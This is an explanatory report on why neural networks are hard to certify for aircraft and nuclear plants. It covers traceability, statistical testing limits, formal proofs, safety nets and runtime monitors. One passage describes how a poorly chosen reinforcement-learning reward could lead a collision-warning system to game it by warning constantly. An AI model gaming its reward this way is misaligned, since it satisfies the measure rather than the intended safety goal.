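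Engineers can still trace the code, but they learn very little from it. A network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add numbers. Each line can be traced to a requirement such as "multiply the inputs by the weights", but not to "warn of an aircraft on a collision course". With different weights, the same lines could recognise runways or cats. Tracing backwards does not reveal unwanted behaviour either, because that behaviour is in the weights rather than in surplus lines of code. Adelard describes a medical network that learns to recognise a hospital's name on an X-ray, because most of the positive examples came from that hospital. A collision-warning network could similarly learn to associate hazy skies with danger, and a reviewer would find no line of code about haze.

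The developer should test the network on new videos. But testing at 24 and 26 seconds works only if the engineers know where the behaviour changes and can rely on there being no unexpected behaviour in between. Adelard points out that both assumptions may fail for a network, whose errors can occur far from any boundary an engineer would think to test. Large samples of test data can partly make up for this, within statistical limits.

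Structural coverage is the only step that the network passes easily, and it does so because the measure is poorly suited to it. Every video frame goes through the same multiplications, so a single frame runs nearly every statement in the code. The main branch is often just a check on whether a unit's input is positive. If it is, the unit passes the input on, and otherwise it outputs zero. One frame will usually send some units each way, which is enough even for level A. But a network with 1,000 such units has up to 2^1000 combinations of active and inactive units, and it processes the image differently in each. A handful of tests could therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage while exploring almost none of the network's behaviour.

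Adelard argues that the lack of a specification is to be expected, because if engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably program it and would not need AI. This is usually true of networks that interpret images, but not of all networks. Aviation also adopts machine learning where it can do a job more efficiently than conventional engineering, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. If a network replaces a huge table of precomputed answers to save memory, for example, the table is its specification, and engineers can compare the two. Such a network should be considerably easier to certify than one that looks for gliders.

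Zietsman says DO-178C breaks down partly because AI is non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. This is true of many language models, which generate text partly at random. But a network that stopped learning before installation and only detects aircraft will normally give the same output for the same video. Zietsman also quotes a better explanation from CoDANN, a project of EASA and the company Daedalean: the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". An engineer can repeat a test of the network and get the same result, but that result doesn't reveal much about how the network will perform on a different video.

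### Where DO-178C still works

Engineers can still use the standard to check that the software on the aircraft runs the network correctly. They can show that the code does its arithmetic properly and finishes on time, and according to Adelard, analysis tools can prove that it contains no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero. These checks rule out a class of ordinary software faults, but they do not establish that the network's weights are any good.

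The standard also allows for AI that writes conventional code. If a language model had drafted the line with the three conditions, engineers could trace it, test it and measure its coverage as if a person had written it. EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools in approved organisations. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on that output in safety-related work without such a check. Machine learning is therefore difficult to certify mostly when networks operate in the aircraft, and much less so when AI helps to design it.

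### Nuclear power's two legs

Nuclear regulators were wary of software long before anyone proposed using neural networks in a plant. In the UK, an operator that wants to use software in a safety system has to justify it in two separate ways, called "legs". ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), written by Adelard, describes both legs in detail.

Production excellence means showing that the developer worked to a high standard from the first specification to the finished system. The developer has to follow accepted design standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. Independent confidence-building means that a separate team checks the finished software completely, preferably by different methods, and reviews the design process and the test programme. Different people using different methods may find faults that the developer missed.

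ONR does not assume that even this produces perfect software. Its guidance tells developers to avoid errors, to find and remove the ones they made, and to design the system to tolerate the ones they missed. In the 2021 report, Adelard also identified three interpretations of how the two legs fit together, and found little theory to connect using a particular technique with how often the finished system would fail. Standards committees had instead relied on the judgement of experts who had assessed many conventional systems. Part of the problem with AI is therefore an old weakness in the rules that experience makes up for with conventional software, but not yet with machine learning.

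In its 2026 report, Adelard finds that AI weakens both legs. A developer will struggle to show production excellence with little settled good practice to follow. Machine-learning projects are often experimental, and their methods vary with the data, the algorithm and the resources available, so a standard could go out of date soon after publication. Better standards would also help only up to a point. In conventional development, engineers can catch mistakes from one stage at the next by comparing the design with the requirements and the code with the design, but they cannot check a network's weights this way.

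The independent team can analyse the code that runs the network, but it can often learn about the trained model only by testing it, which is difficult for the same reasons as testing the collision network.

This also makes having two legs less valuable, because the developer and the independent team both rely on tests with sample data. If both use records from a plant that has never had a certain kind of leak, neither will discover that the network misses such leaks. Adelard describes the same problem where a developer splits one data set into training and test data, because whatever is systematically missing from one will be missing from the other.

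Adelard calls the difficulty of specifying and testing AI "effectively insurmountable with the currently available technologies" for all but the simplest applications. It concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software. Adelard bases this conclusion on engineering argument rather than measured failure rates, but ONR hired the consultancy to work out how to allow AI, and Adelard expects large benefits from AI.

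A plant may still be able to use AI under the ALARP test. The operator could argue that the AI's failures would be harmless, that another part of the system would keep them from causing harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. A network that misses some leaks might be worth having if inspectors now miss more. The argument would have to cover the whole system, including the people in it, because the operator could not establish enough about the network alone.

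ONR's principles discourage designers from relying on human intervention as a safeguard. Designers should minimise the need for human action to keep a plant safe, and when a fault develops quickly, nobody should have to intervene in the first 30 minutes. Adelard suggested in 2021 that these principles may rest on an unstated assumption that engineered systems are more reliable than people. That assumption is false when an operator adds a human supervisor because its AI is not reliable enough.

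### Failures, repairs and continued learning

Safety engineers normally list the ways each component can fail and then work out what each failure would do to the plant. Without a complete specification, they can't be sure what counts as a failure. Adelard notes that AI systems sometimes achieve their goals in ways their developers did not anticipate. An operator who sees only the first steps may be unable to tell an unusual but sound plan from the start of a malfunction, and may intervene when it would have been safer not to.

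To repair a written collision warning that came too late, engineers could change 25 seconds to 30, use the trace to find the affected tests, and run those again. If the network missed gliders, they could retrain it with more videos of gliders, but retraining can change weights throughout the network, and it might then miss helicopters that it used to recognise. Adelard considers such repairs likely to introduce new errors, possibly on inputs unrelated to the original problem. Even reordering the same training data can produce a significantly different model. The developer therefore has to validate the whole network again after each repair.

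Programmers often break one thing while fixing another, so Adelard is probably too optimistic in saying that developers of conventional software can show relatively easily that a repair has introduced no new faults. But programmers can usually narrow down where to look for those faults, and nobody knows how to do that for any but the simplest neural networks.

Changes around the network cause similar problems. Conventional software that accepts a certain range of temperatures should work equally well across that range, whereas a network tends to work best on the readings most common in its training data. Its performance could decline as a sensor ages or the plant starts to run differently, even if every reading stays within the permitted range. Developers can guard against this by training on more varied data, though this reduces accuracy somewhat. Adelard warns that keeping the justification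 up to date may be feasible only for systems that will change very little. Plants in this industry, however, run for decades and replace much of their equipment in that time.

If a system keeps learning in service, its behaviour changes without anyone deciding to repair it. To justify the system in advance, the operator would have to show that every change would be safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Adelard would limit such systems to places where nothing they could do would cause harm, such as an enclosed area where a robot is physically unable to create a hazard. Freezing the network before installation avoids the problem, and most proposals from regulators and standards bodies so far assume that developers will do so.

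### What IEC 61508 says about AI

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 (least demanding) to 4 (most demanding), and rates software techniques at each level. The 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

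A developer may still use a technique that the standard does not recommend after explaining the reasons and agreeing them with the assessor, so the entry is not a ban on AI, though people sometimes cite it as one. It also covers only AI that responds to faults while a system is running, not machine learning in general, and it predates modern image recognition. The entry is good evidence that engineers were cautious about AI in safety functions well before the current boom, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a network that interprets camera images could meet SIL 2.

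ISO and IEC published a separate report on AI and functional safety in 2024. But according to Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessing systems in use.

### How regulators and standards bodies have responded

Aviation has the most detailed proposals for filling these gaps. EASA has written guidance and proposed rules, and the SAE and EUROCAE committee has drafted a technical standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EASA's Levels 1 to 3 describe how much the AI does on its own, while level C in the draft standard is an assurance level.

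| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications, November 2025 | Data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, June 2026 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| ED-324/ARP6983, Issue 1 | Draft standard | Supervised learning that stops before use, up to level C |

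EASA's main idea is learning assurance, in which developers collect evidence about the data and training process, as they would about the design and code of conventional software. For the collision warning, the developer would first declare an operating domain, such as daylight and a range of up to 3 kilometres. It would then have to show that the videos represent that domain, with enough gliders, low sun and mountain backgrounds, and that people labelled them correctly. After training, it would test the network on separate data and check that small disturbances in the image do not change the result. It would also check the version installed in the aircraft and monitor its performance in service.

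This fills part of the gap in traceability. It isn't useful for an assessor to ask why a weight has a certain value, but the assessor can ask why only 2 per cent of the videos show gliders, and someone at the company should be able to answer. The assessor still can't trace a particular behaviour of the network to the data that produced it. EASA acknowledges that developers may find it difficult to fully describe the behaviour of learned systems by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. Learning assurance makes the training data a much better specification, but the data are still a set of examples.

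Until formal rules exist, EASA can apply its guidance to individual projects by referring to the concept paper in a Certification Review Item, a document it uses to settle how an applicant will deal with an issue on a particular aircraft. In the 2024 edition, EASA also reports that aviation's high safety standards are pushing "certain applicants" towards knowledge-based AI, in which people write the rules and facts that the system reasons from. EASA does not say how many applicants this describes, and most proposals it receives still use machine learning. But this is direct evidence, which the text of a rule cannot provide, that assurance affects what companies choose to build. It also suggests that these companies are not averse to AI in general, since they chose another kind.

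The November 2025 proposal would turn the guidance for Levels 1 and 2 into formal specifications. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI, and expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety. It creates a general framework, which EASA still has to adapt to the rules for each part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would do this. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, on subjects from aircraft design to ground handling.

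EASA's June 2026 concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to advanced automation (Level 3). It also covers reinforcement learning, where a developer specifies a reward instead of labelled examples. Adelard points out that the reward then has to represent the requirements correctly, and that a poorly chosen one can produce very strange behaviour. If the collision system lost points only for collisions, it might learn to warn the pilot constantly. This guidance helps developers plan, but it does not commit EASA to approving anything.

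ED-324/ARP6983 has taken longer than the committee hoped. Work began in 2019, and a first ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments, including from non-members, until mid-September 2025. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but Zietsman gives December 2026 as the target.

The draft groups one or more trained models and the data processing they need into a single "machine learning constituent". Engineers assure this constituent as a unit and follow the existing standards for the rest of the system. Zietsman describes the change as a move from tracing code to tracing the history of data and models, and from exact behaviour to statistical limits on performance. An assessor would accept that the collision network misses some aircraft, provided it misses few enough within its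 operating domain. Issue 1 leaves out information security and human factors, so it does not address whether the pilot would notice a missed warning.

The draft standard's most important limit is its ceiling at level C. Developers cannot use it for functions that the safety analysis assigns to level A or B, whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. A camera that helps a pilot to look out might qualify, depending on what else protects the aircraft, but flight controls that could cause a crash would not. The committee still excluded these functions after six years of work on a standard specifically for machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE explain the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. This strongly supports the assurance half of Habli and colleagues' claim, but it shows a lack of confidence in 2025 and does not prove that nobody will ever certify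 a network at level A. The committee plans a second issue that will cover more techniques.

The FAA is also trying to adapt existing principles to AI instead of replacing them, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. The agency's current work, like EASA's, covers model validation, data quality, human oversight and monitoring after deployment. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for the agency's work in this area, so developers cannot certify products against it.

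The NRC's strategic plan likewise prepares the agency to assess AI. In September 2024, the NRC and the British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper of considerations for developers. The regulators sort AI systems by how independently they act and how serious their failure would be. They warn that people may second-guess a good system or stop checking one that usually works, and suggest that conventional software could act as a guardrail.

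In the *Route Map*, Adelard also takes into account how easily failures can be detected. It rates a system that could significantly affect safety functions as medium risk if its failures are easy to detect, and as high risk if they are not. This matters particularly for AI, because a network can produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable. These ratings help a regulator decide how much evidence to demand, but they do not provide any of that evidence.

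### Understanding and control as legal duties

Nuclear rules also bear on moral accountability. Under ONR's fundamental principles, the person or organisation responsible for a facility has prime responsibility for its safety and must demonstrate "effective understanding and control" of its hazards. The requirement for understanding and control is very close to the epistemic and control conditions for blame, although ONR's purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

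Adelard's 2021 report for ONR distinguishes between understanding why a system did something and understanding it well enough to predict what it will do next. Adelard considered neither feasible for most commercial AI products at the time. Read strictly, the principle would therefore exclude such products from any role in which they could cause an accident or fail to prevent one. Adelard did not go that far, and asked ONR to clarify how much understanding an operator needs.

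Other parts of the rules are more permissive. An operator that contracts out work must be able to specify it, supervise it and judge the result, and Adelard found this requirement compatible with "black box" systems in the plant. Operators presumably already use equipment whose inner workings only the supplier knows. Someone at the supplier can usually explain why conventional equipment behaved as it did, and the operator can demand that explanation, but the supplier of a neural network may have no one who can give it.

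EASA recommends that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but it does not answer that question. The nuclear principles make understanding and control part of the safety assessment, so they do not show how much accountability matters separately from safety.

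## How much testing, proof and monitoring can show about a neural network

A developer who cannot trace a network's behaviour to a written specification could try to measure how often it fails. If the collision-warning network flew for long enough without missing an aircraft, its record would be good evidence of safety, regardless of its weights. For the most critical functions, though, collecting enough evidence would take too long to be practical.

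### How long a failure-free test has to run

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of r failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. A system that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a 1,000-hour test without failing and a 5 per cent chance of getting through a 3,000-hour one.

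So if a system gets through 3,000 hours without a failure, either it fails less often than once in 1,000 hours or it had the kind of luck that comes at most 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence. To support a failure rate r at confidence 1 − a, an engineer sets e^(−rt) equal to a and solves for t:

t = −ln(a) / r

At 95 per cent confidence, a is 0.05 and −ln(a) is almost exactly 3. The test must therefore last three times the average time between failures that the developer wants to claim. The table shows the resulting test lengths for the failure rates that the FAA allows.

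| Severity of failure | Allowed rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

To support the figure in the last row, every airliner in the world would have to carry the system for about 31 years without a single failure, assuming 2025's rate of 38.7 million flights a year and an average flight of perhaps two and a half hours. Accepting a lower level of confidence helps little, since even 50 per cent confidence would require about 700 million hours.

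*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, made a similar calculation for a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. They thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten units.

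The table also fits the ceiling in the draft ED-324, which is level C, the level for major failures. A hundred aircraft running continuously could complete the 300,000 test hours for a major failure in about four months, which is expensive but possible. The ceiling falls roughly where direct testing stops being practical, though the committee did not give this as its reason.

Some safety systems are easier to test because they act only when something else goes wrong. A reactor's emergency shutdown system might be allowed to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when it is needed. The same formula, with demands in place of hours, gives a required test of about 30,000 demands without a failure. A simulator that ran one demand a minute would finish in three weeks.

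Real requirements can be much stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B needed a failure probability of one in 10 million demands, and the one proposed for the UK EPR, a later design, needed one in a billion. Demonstrating these by testing would take 30 million and 3 billion failure-free demands, respectively. With 1,000 simulators each running one demand a minute, the tests would last three weeks for Sizewell B and almost six years for the UK EPR.

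Cheap computing has therefore made long tests much more feasible for protection systems than in 1993. But as Littlewood and Strigini point out, engineers then have to worry whether the simulator is realistic and whether they can trust the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output was right. The oracle is simple for a system that must act above a certain temperature, but for a network that looks for gliders, someone has to know what is in each of the 30 million images.

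### Why conventional software passes anyway

This arithmetic applies equally to conventional flight software, which also does not get 3 billion hours of testing before its first flight.

Debugging does not solve the problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports on a military-style command and control program whose developers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing tends to first reveal the faults that cause frequent failures, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

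Each repair might also introduce a new fault, especially if it involves retraining a network, and only another long run without failures could show that it had not.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a system runs for t hours without a failure, an engineer with no prior information should give it a 50 per cent chance of running for another t hours without one. After a flawless 1,000-hour test, the engineer should therefore give it an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and only a 10 per cent chance of surviving the next 9,000. An engineer who concludes after such a test that the system will probably run for a million hours must have more or less believed it beforehand.

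In aviation, confidence in software comes from the development process. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation guidance deliberately gives software no failure probability. Engineers calculate such probabilities only for hardware and rely on assurance levels for software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding safety functions but acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

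Littlewood and Strigini criticized the aviation approach. In their paraphrase, which they admit some people called a caricature, the rules required a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted a different method that was insufficient. A good record with a development method gives only modest support to the next product. If ten projects in a row have succeeded, and an engineer knows nothing else about the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11 in 12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, far above one in a billion.

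Aviation's record is much better than this calculation suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents that did involve software to faults in the requirements. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not properly address what the flight-control software would do if a single sensor failed. Airliners fly roughly 100 million hours a year and have flown well over a billion hours on software developed this way. The method as a whole therefore has nearly that much evidence behind it, although no individual program did before it entered service.

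Developers of neural networks cannot follow the steps that produced conventional software's track record, so that record is not evidence that neural networks are reliable. Regulators cannot measure one-in-a-billion reliability in either kind of system, but they accepted this limit for conventional software because of its record. This is probably the best explanation of why they treat the two differently. The argument for trusting conventional software is therefore partly historical. If learned components built up a long record in less critical functions, regulators would have a similar reason to trust them, but that record is still very short.

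### When the conditions change

Even a long test measures reliability only under the conditions of the test. A network that has stopped learning is always right on some inputs and always wrong on others. Pai defines its probability of failure as the sum of the probabilities of the inputs it gets wrong. This probability therefore depends on both the network and how often each input occurs.

Suppose a collision-warning network misses 1 in 1,000 gliders in good light and 1 in 20 when the sun is low. If the sun is low in 1 per cent of encounters, the network misses about 1 glider in 670 overall. If an airline then uses it on evening flights, where the sun is low in 30 per cent of encounters, the same network misses about 1 in 64, about ten times the earlier rate.

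If engineers know about low sun, they can test for it separately and recalculate, or keep it out of the operating domain, but they cannot do this for a condition that nobody has thought to record. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers did not know how to describe how demanding an environment was for a program, so they could not convert a failure rate from one environment to another. A bridge designer can allow for uncertainty by building for twice the expected load, but there is no obvious equivalent safety margin for a picture of the sky.

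In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose making the conditions part of the certificate. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer would then use statistical tools to estimate whether the system meets that limit, without needing access to the system's weights. This would help accountability because the authority would have to state publicly how much failure is acceptable. Levy and Perl expect that decision to affect civil liability.

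Their main tool, RoMA, makes many slightly altered copies of one input, such as a photograph, and records the network's confidence score for its highest-scoring wrong answer on each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer's score would cross a chosen threshold. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of the same kind and averages the results.

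In one comparison, RoMA's estimates for small collision-avoidance networks came within 1 per cent of exact calculations, and took under 16 minutes while the exact method took hours. That accuracy is useful for estimating moderate failure rates, but if "1 per cent" means one percentage point, the error could be ten million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. RoMA can produce a figure that small from a few thousand samples only by assuming that the curve keeps its shape far beyond anything in the sample. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption does not hold everywhere.

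Confirming the smallest figures by averaging would take far too many inputs. gRoMA limits its error with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true one. By that inequality, about 18,000 inputs are enough to estimate an average to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, but estimating it to within one in a billion at the same confidence would take nearly 2 billion billion.

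### What a proof covers

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the basic difficulty of such proofs using a tiny network whose output always equals its input. One way to build this network is with two hidden units. The first gives the input if it is positive and zero otherwise, while the second gives the input with its sign reversed if it is negative and zero otherwise. The output is the first unit's value minus the second's. Testing the network on 3 and −5 leaves all other numbers unchecked, but simple algebra can cover every number by treating positive and negative inputs as two cases (zero fits either).

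Each extra unit in a neural network can double the number of cases to check. Katz and colleagues studied 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, and each network had 300 such units. Checking every combination separately could mean 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Their program, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, an input that would make the network break a stated rule. It sets many units aside and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. If it can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved that the network follows the rule.

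With this method they proved, for example, that a network would always output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away, and never if it was close and on a collision course. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small disturbances would not change the advice. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete. Someone who has a counterexample can check it quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. Such a method would also quickly solve a huge family of other hard problems. The result does not establish how fast the work must grow as networks get larger, and many individual cases are manageable.

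The tools have improved a great deal since then. Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days or never finished. In the 2026 round of the annual competition for these tools, each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems had a time limit of 116 seconds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The field is also growing. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and a year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets.

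The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The problems for it were much narrower, however, and concerned whether small changes to the pixels of a particular photograph could alter the network's answer. The organisers used reduced versions of more complicated designs, including image models with only two or three layers that were right about 60 per cent of the time. Another set of problems involved checking whether a network would still recognise an object if the camera moved by a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than an aircraft's camera vibrates.

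These attempts at proof can also show how fragile a network is. One network, trained with current methods for making proofs easier, correctly identified 57 per cent of a set of small test pictures. For only 35 per cent of the pictures, a tool could prove that the answer would stay correct under any change of up to about 3 per cent in each pixel's brightness. The tool ran out of time on just over 1 per cent, so for roughly a fifth of all the pictures it must have found a change that made a right answer wrong. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

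For systems that use cameras, deciding what to prove is a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. ACAS Xu takes distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so an engineer can define "far away". No such definition exists for a glider in an image, so researchers start from a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that the network gives the same answer for all nearly identical photographs. The proof does not cover photographs that differ more than that, such as one of another glider.

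One way around this is to use a second network that generates images. In another set of competition problems, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the tools check whether the network being tested estimates that distance correctly for whole ranges of distances and backgrounds. This is much closer to the property that matters, but the proof covers only the images the generator can draw, so someone still has to show that real roads look like them.

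AI has become good at proving things about software. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One of the properties was that a program would not crash with a memory error, which means the same thing for almost any program. There is no comparably general statement of what it means to recognise a glider. AI can also help to build the checking tools. The tool that came second in the 2026 competition was written in two months, mostly by an AI model under its developers' direction. Better tools will let engineers prove more of the properties they can specify, but will not give them a definition of recognising a glider.

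A proof about a trained network must also hold after the network is installed on the aircraft's computer, which may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, suggest leaving a margin for these differences. If the network's error must not exceed 10 metres and its largest error in testing was 8 metres, the installed version is allowed to differ from the original by up to 2 metres. They applied the method to several industrial networks and found that the installed versions could keep the required properties, so this problem seems solvable.

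### Safety nets

When a neural network replaces a table of precomputed answers, engineers can avoid relying on the network's accuracy. Designers of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems calculate the best advice for each situation in advance and store it in a table. These tables are too big for current aircraft computers, so researchers tried to compress them into neural networks.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for two simplified, open-source systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They trained small networks to reproduce the tables and checked the networks' advice in every situation listed. They saved the situations the networks got wrong, with the original tables' answers, in a smaller table called a safety net. In use, the system checks the safety net first. It gives the stored answer if the situation is there and otherwise uses the network's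 advice.

| System | Situations checked | Networks correct | Combined size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal (turn left or right) | About 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical (climb or descend) | About 36 million | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

The vertical networks alone would give the wrong advice in about 800,000 of the listed situations. With the safety net, the system gives the right advice in all of them. Both systems would fit on a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory, while a table-based version of ACAS X needs at least 4 GiB. A worse network would need a larger safety net, but the combination would still be correct. Christensen and colleagues argue that this approach satisfies several of EASA's objectives by design, which seems right for the listed situations.

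Real aircraft also fly between the listed situations. The horizontal table has 41 values for each angle, or about one for every nine degrees, and the system rounds each measurement to the nearest listed value. The guarantee doesn't establish that the advice found this way is right. In an earlier version, other researchers proved agreement across whole regions, but only for a small part of the problem. The simplified systems are much smaller than real ones. The horizontal system assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion situations in each part of its table, compared with 53,792 in theirs.

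Safety nets are convincing for networks that replace an existing table, but they do not help with a camera system used to detect gliders.

### Monitors that check the network in use

Engineers can also try to catch a network's mistakes during use with a runtime monitor, a simpler, separately assured mechanism that checks the network's output and can override it.

Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses 1 in 10,000 errors. Multiplying the two rates gives one uncaught error in 10 million hours, which meets the FAA's limit for hazardous failures. Engineers could plausibly test each component separately, whereas testing directly against that limit would take 30 million hours.

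The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that whatever confuses the network does not also make the monitor more likely to fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of the network's errors happen in thick haze, where the monitor misses half of them. The monitor then misses about 1 error in 200 overall, so an uncaught error occurs about once in 200,000 hours. If 10 per cent of the errors happen in haze, an uncaught error occurs about once in 20,000 hours, 500 times the rate originally calculated.

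An engineer could try to measure the monitor's miss rate on the network's real errors. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than 1 in 10,000, the monitor would have to catch 30,000 errors in a row. The network makes one error every 1,000 hours, so collecting that many would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the network and monitor together. Engineers could create artificial errors much faster, but only of kinds that somebody had thought of.

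Butler and Finelli made the same point about systems that run several versions of a program and compare their outputs by vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions fail independently, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

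Experiments give good reason to expect such overlaps. In one, described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others. A hazy picture, for example, is hard for almost any camera-based system, and two networks trained on similar pictures could well share more weaknesses than two teams of programmers.

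A monitor is more likely to be independent if it does a different and easier job than the system it monitors. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defining a region in which the whole system is safe and having the monitor keep the system within it. A reactor's protection system can do this with a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow. It only needs to detect whether the reactor is approaching a limit, not judge whether a learned controller made a good decision. Engineers can write the monitor as conventional software, with a specification and traceability, and test it with tens of thousands of simulated demands. The tests still need to include the unusual situations a learned controller might create, since these may differ from the ones a human operator would create.

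Monitoring works best where the monitor has a safe action to take. It can shut down a reactor, but it cannot stop an airliner in mid-air, so it would need another way to fly the aircraft. Monitoring also works better for control than for perception. A monitor would have to find a glider itself, perhaps with radar, to detect that a camera had missed it. If the radar were reliable enough to trust, the aircraft might not need the camera. An operator could also use a person as the monitor, but the person's miss rate would be unknown too.

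Bloomfield and Rushby think AI developers have paid too little attention to this kind of architecture. They examined safety frameworks from companies and governments and found that these relied on weak forms of assurance, such as "red teaming", in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, followed by adjustments to the same model, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They are more sympathetic to proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI, which combine a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a program that checks the AI against both. But those proposals explicitly cover only three of the eight steps they identify in engineering critical systems. The missing steps include analysing the hazards and checking that the safety requirements deal with them. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the accidents of modern aircraft to these steps.

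## Trial approvals: what regulators and developers found when they assessed AI systems

An operator may not need to show that a neural network is reliable if the rest of the system can tolerate its mistakes. Whether the system can do so depends on the plant or aircraft, so regulators and developers have worked through specific proposals to find out what a convincing safety case would need. In nuclear power they have mostly done this in regulatory sandboxes, structured exercises in which regulators and industry examine a proposed use without making a binding decision.

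### Planning for the AI to fail

ONR and Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes a 2023 pilot of the world's first regulatory sandbox in the nuclear industry. Nuclear companies suggested possible uses of AI, and an expert panel chose two. Adelard then drafted a mock safety case that rested on three claims: the requirements are clear enough, the system initially meets them, and it will continue to meet them. In workshops, regulators, operators and AI specialists discussed what evidence each claim would need and whether anything would rule the system out.

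One proposal was for a robotic glovebox. Gloveboxes are sealed boxes in which technicians currently process highly radioactive material by hand, and the main hazards are a leak and harm to the technician. In one version, a person would steer robotic arms remotely and the AI would resist movements that might cause a collision. In the other, the AI would do the whole job under remote supervision.

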